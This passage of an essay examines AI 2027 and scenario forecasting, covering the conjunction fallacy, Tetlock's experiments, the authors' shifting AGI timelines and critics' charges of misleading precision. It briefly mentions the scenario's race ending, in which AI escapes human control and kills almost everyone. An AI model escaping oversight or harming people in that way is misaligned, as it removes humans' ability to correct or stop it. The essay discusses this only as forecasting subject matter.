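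He now considers this partly right. Companies did begin with flat denials and have since tried other approaches, but he thinks he gave too much weight to market forces. Collier argued that the developers of Claude and Grok chose those chatbots' personalities mainly out of conviction. He had still asked a good question, which a tally of hits and misses doesn't measure.

Kokotajlo also argues that stories make disagreements concrete. People who argue about a "fast takeoff" may have different things in mind, and they can find out by describing what they expect to happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones people wrote.

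One reader who did respond, Taylor Lunt, listed what he expected by the end of 2027 in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025). He predicted that AI would not have automated AI research and that people would widely accept that language models had reached a plateau. Lifland replied that he agreed with most of the list as a median forecast. Kokotajlo then asked Lunt when AI would outperform the best programmers. Lunt guessed 2050, with very low confidence, while Kokotajlo thought it would probably happen within about five years. The story prompted the exchange, but the two men found where they disagreed by comparing dates.

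Readers can also agree with a story without seeing where it leads. Kokotajlo later wrote that many people who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away had found *What 2026 looks like* about right. He had meant the story to continue with an AI takeover in 2027, but he never finished that chapter. Asking these readers to forecast the date of a takeover would have revealed that they disagreed with him.

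### The trade-off between plausibility and detail

Lifland accepts that detail makes a story less likely to be true. As an example, he said the writers had to choose goals for the AI system, and he recalled that they gave their choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Choosing the likeliest event at every step causes a different problem. Lifland imagined a 3% chance each month that something extremely strange happens. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome would never include such an event. But over two years, the chance of at least one is:

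1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52

A future with no surprises is slightly less likely than one with at least one, although any particular surprise the writer picks will probably be wrong. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more strange events, but he knew critics would have seized on each of them.

Working in a team may have made the scenario tamer too. Kokotajlo told a forum reader, Thane (2025), that it was more cautious than his 2021 story because it had several authors, limited space and more outside scrutiny. He added that the team had deleted many subplots. Deleting a subplot makes the remaining text more likely to be true, but it can remove the kind of surprise a realistic history would contain.

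### The conjunction fallacy

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people break this rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known problem, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. Asked which was more probable, 85% of 142 students chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The longer description fits Linda better, but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

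In some of their other experiments, one group of people judged a short forecast and a separate group judged a more detailed version.

| Who answered | Shorter prediction | Average estimate | More detailed prediction | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood somewhere in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
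| Forecasting professionals | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
| Forecasting professionals | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

All the predictions were for 1983, and the averages are geometric means. The professionals were 115 participants at a 1982 forecasting congress, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. Their estimate for the suspension of relations was more than three times as high when the question included an invasion that could cause the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman warned that a detailed scenario can seem more likely because it gives a cause, even though the cause is one more thing that has to happen.

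Rewording a question can greatly reduce the error. In another problem, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the question asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made this error. Counting cases seems to make it easier to see that one group includes the other.

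### Tetlock's scenario exercises

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, whose research group later identified the superforecasters, describes exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan. Experts gave probabilities to outcomes such as Canada staying together or breaking up, then considered detailed ways each could happen. As they considered more specific paths, they raised the probabilities of many of these paths without lowering those of the others enough. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to more than one, so they could not all be right.

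Tetlock found a similar effect in judgments about past events. When experts on the Cuban missile crisis thought through specific ways it could have turned violent, they considered a violent outcome more likely, but did not lower their probability of a peaceful one to match.

The exercises had the largest effect on the experts he called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes found it easier to imagine how each scenario could come true. Their open-mindedness usually helped their forecasts, but in these exercises it led them to give too much probability to too many futures.

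If an expert's probabilities add up to more than 100%, she can rescale them. Suppose she gives four outcomes 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%, which add up to 130%. Dividing each by 1.3 gives about 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%. But if she had worked through only the first scenario, she might have raised its probability to 40% without noticing anything wrong, because she would have had no total to check.

### Do these findings apply to long scenarios?

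The conjunction rule applies to a book as much as to a sentence, but the conjunction fallacy may not be equally strong in both. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting questions were a sentence long, and people answered them without research. *AI 2027* has dozens of connected events, footnotes and boxes that explain the writers' uncertainty. Its many causal links could make the fallacy worse. But readers may also grow suspicious after many dramatic events, and the boxes may help those who open them. There seems to be no published experiment in which some people read a long AI scenario, others read only its main claims, and both groups then estimated the same probabilities.

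The experiment with the professionals can also be read in favour of stories. The two groups' averages were inconsistent, but this doesn't show which was wrong. Perhaps the people who saw only the short prediction hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland, and so underestimated the probability that relations would be suspended. If so, the detailed version corrected a failure of imagination. Kokotajlo makes the same claim for scenarios when he says a possibility can seem more plausible once he has worked through it.

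Tetlock's results limit this defence. Some of his experts may have been right to raise some of their probabilities, but they can't all have been right to raise so many at once. Someone who finds a scenario more convincing after reading it should therefore work through a few rival scenarios in similar detail before changing a forecast. *AI 2027* has two endings, partly because the team worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. But both endings share the same events up to late 2027, so comparing them can't correct an inflated estimate of how soon AI will automate research.

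### The year in the title

When *AI 2027* came out, none of its main authors had 2027 as their median forecast for AGI, meaning AI that beats top human experts at practically every cognitive task. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland saw an even chance of AGI.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
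|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, when work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when the scenario came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The title year matched Kokotajlo's median when the work began, but it was 11 years earlier than Lifland's. By publication it was only the team's modal (most likely) year. Lifland said that moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029, or changing how fast AI improves in it, would have taken a lot of work. Revising a probability only requires replacing a number, but revising a story may require rewriting everything after the change, so a scenario can end up describing what its writers used to believe.

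In early 2026, newspapers reported that the team had changed its mind. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Lifland and colleagues objected that several articles had compared the old modal year with a new median, and had presented results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. Comparing the old mode of mid-2027 with Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 suggests a delay of about three and a half years, but his median had moved by only about two and a half. His modal year had moved less, to 2028 or 2029.

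Later in 2026, the team moved its forecast dates earlier again, and by November it expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027 unless companies slowed down. The title may therefore prove more accurate than it looked in January, but that wouldn't make it a good guide to what the writers believed in April 2025.

### Do the clarifications answer the charge of misleading precision?

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks. Lifland told AXRP that this was far more attention than he had expected, and that the title made people focus on the date more than the team had anticipated. He thought many readers had learned that AGI could arrive soon, which was roughly the team's message, but that some had fixed on 2027 exactly. Nobody seems to have surveyed readers before and after they read it, so this is only his impression.

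Lunt argued that the presentation made guesses look like research. He compared it to someone who says he is "highly uncertain" when he will die, but names 5 January 2073 at three seconds past 4:18 in the afternoon. He also traced one of the forecasts in the 193 pages of supporting material back to its source. To estimate how long people would need to get from AI that replaces the best programmers to AI that replaces the best researchers, the writers had considered four possibilities:

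| Probability | Years of human research needed |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 30% | 5 |
| 30% | 5 |

The average is 3.5 years, which the team then shortened to allow for AI speeding up the work. Lunt objected that every number in the table is a guess, and that calculating with guesses doesn't turn them into data.

Lifland mostly conceded the point about presentation. He agreed that the forecasts relied heavily on guesswork, said that the summaries probably needed a stronger warning, and thought the team should perhaps have moved the story to a later year. But he disagreed that the guesses were arbitrary, saying that few people had spent as long on the subject and that surveys had informed some of the numbers. He had also hesitated to add warnings in case readers concluded that the forecasts were useless.

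Kokotajlo pointed out that a footnote to the title already explained the team's timelines. Lunt laughed at how easy the footnote was to miss. He accepted that the team hadn't misrepresented anything, but he didn't think more disclaimers would help, because the graphs, citations and exact dates gave the opposite impression.

The clarifications answer the accusation that the writers hid their uncertainty, since they wrote in the original scenario that events could run about five times slower or faster. The clarifications don't fully answer the complaint about the scenario's effect on readers, because the note about modal years and medians appeared near the top of the page only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. By then, many people had seen only the title or a headline. The first paragraph could have given the chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

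But the detailed numbers also helped critics. Lunt could say exactly which assumptions he rejected, and others found mistakes in the timelines model that the team then corrected. Critics couldn't have done either if the team had published only a date.

Lunt also worried that if nothing like the story had happened by 2028, people would treat warnings about AI as they treated predictions of a 2012 apocalypse once 2012 was over. Lifland called this "a very reasonable concern". A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance should expect it not to happen, but people who remember only the title will think the forecast failed.

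### Does it read like science fiction?

Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of *AI 2027* had felt like science fiction to her, and that many readers had asked why they should trust such a story. In an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo said that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, while he was trying to predict what would happen.

That fairly describes his purpose, but the text had others. Lifland thinks Scott Alexander's more engaging rewrite contributed a lot to the scenario's success. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander hoped the story would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. In the story, a whistleblower leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee then votes 6–4 to keep using a dangerous AI system. The writers had no reason to expect 6–4 rather than 7–3. Such details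 make the scene easier to picture, and the conjunction experiments suggest they may also make it easier to believe.

Sounding like science fiction is poor evidence that a forecast is wrong. Kokotajlo suggested asking how strange his 2021 story would have seemed to someone who read it that year. Collier answered that she becomes more sceptical with each further departure from anything in human history, and Kokotajlo agreed that every added layer of speculation makes a story less likely. He also told Thane that *AI 2027* felt more speculative to him than the 2021 story had, which supports Collier's caution.

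### Could the story encourage an arms race?

In *AI 2027*, China steals an American AI system and stays close behind, and American leaders fear that a pause would let China take the lead. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that this part of the story undermines the warning. It quotes an interview in which JD Vance, the US vice-president, was unsure about a pause because China might not pause too. The response concludes that if the writers wanted such people to take a pause seriously, they failed completely.

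Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In the race ending, AI kills almost everyone, which gives a reader who finishes the story a strong reason not to race. But for a reader who accepts the premise that China is close behind and rejects the prediction that AI will escape human control, the story is an argument for going faster. One interview isn't enough to tell how common this reading is, and Vance might have worried about China without the scenario.

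AI Futures Project has since tried to describe a better course in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. Lifland had told AXRP that the scenario would show the US government acting as the team hoped, partly because writing a story forces its authors to work out what an international agreement would require. This answers the complaint that the team offered no alternative to racing, but people who read only the first scenario won't see the alternative.

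### Does writing scenarios improve later forecasts?

No published experiment seems to test this for AI. Scenario writers mostly offer their own experience as evidence, such as Kokotajlo's question about chatbots. The accuracy of his 2021 story doesn't settle the matter either, because he might have forecast just as well without writing it. He told Thane that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had thought the story was about right at the time, which suggests much of its accuracy came from knowledge insiders already shared.

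The closest test comes from the geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA began in 2011. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to probability training, scenario training or no training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). The scenario group learned to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees, and make sure the probabilities of competing outcomes didn't add up to more than one. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but probability training helped more.

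This is modest support for thinking in scenarios, but it provides little evidence about writing a single long story. The training taught people to compare several futures and avoid the error Tetlock had found, whereas someone writing a best-guess scenario spends months on one future.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to write one scenario, write several competing ones, or spend the same time studying trends and base rates, and then score everyone on the same questions. Accuracy scores wouldn't show whether writing scenarios helps forecasters think of useful questions, so researchers could also ask each group to propose new ones and have outside judges rate how useful they are without knowing which group wrote them.
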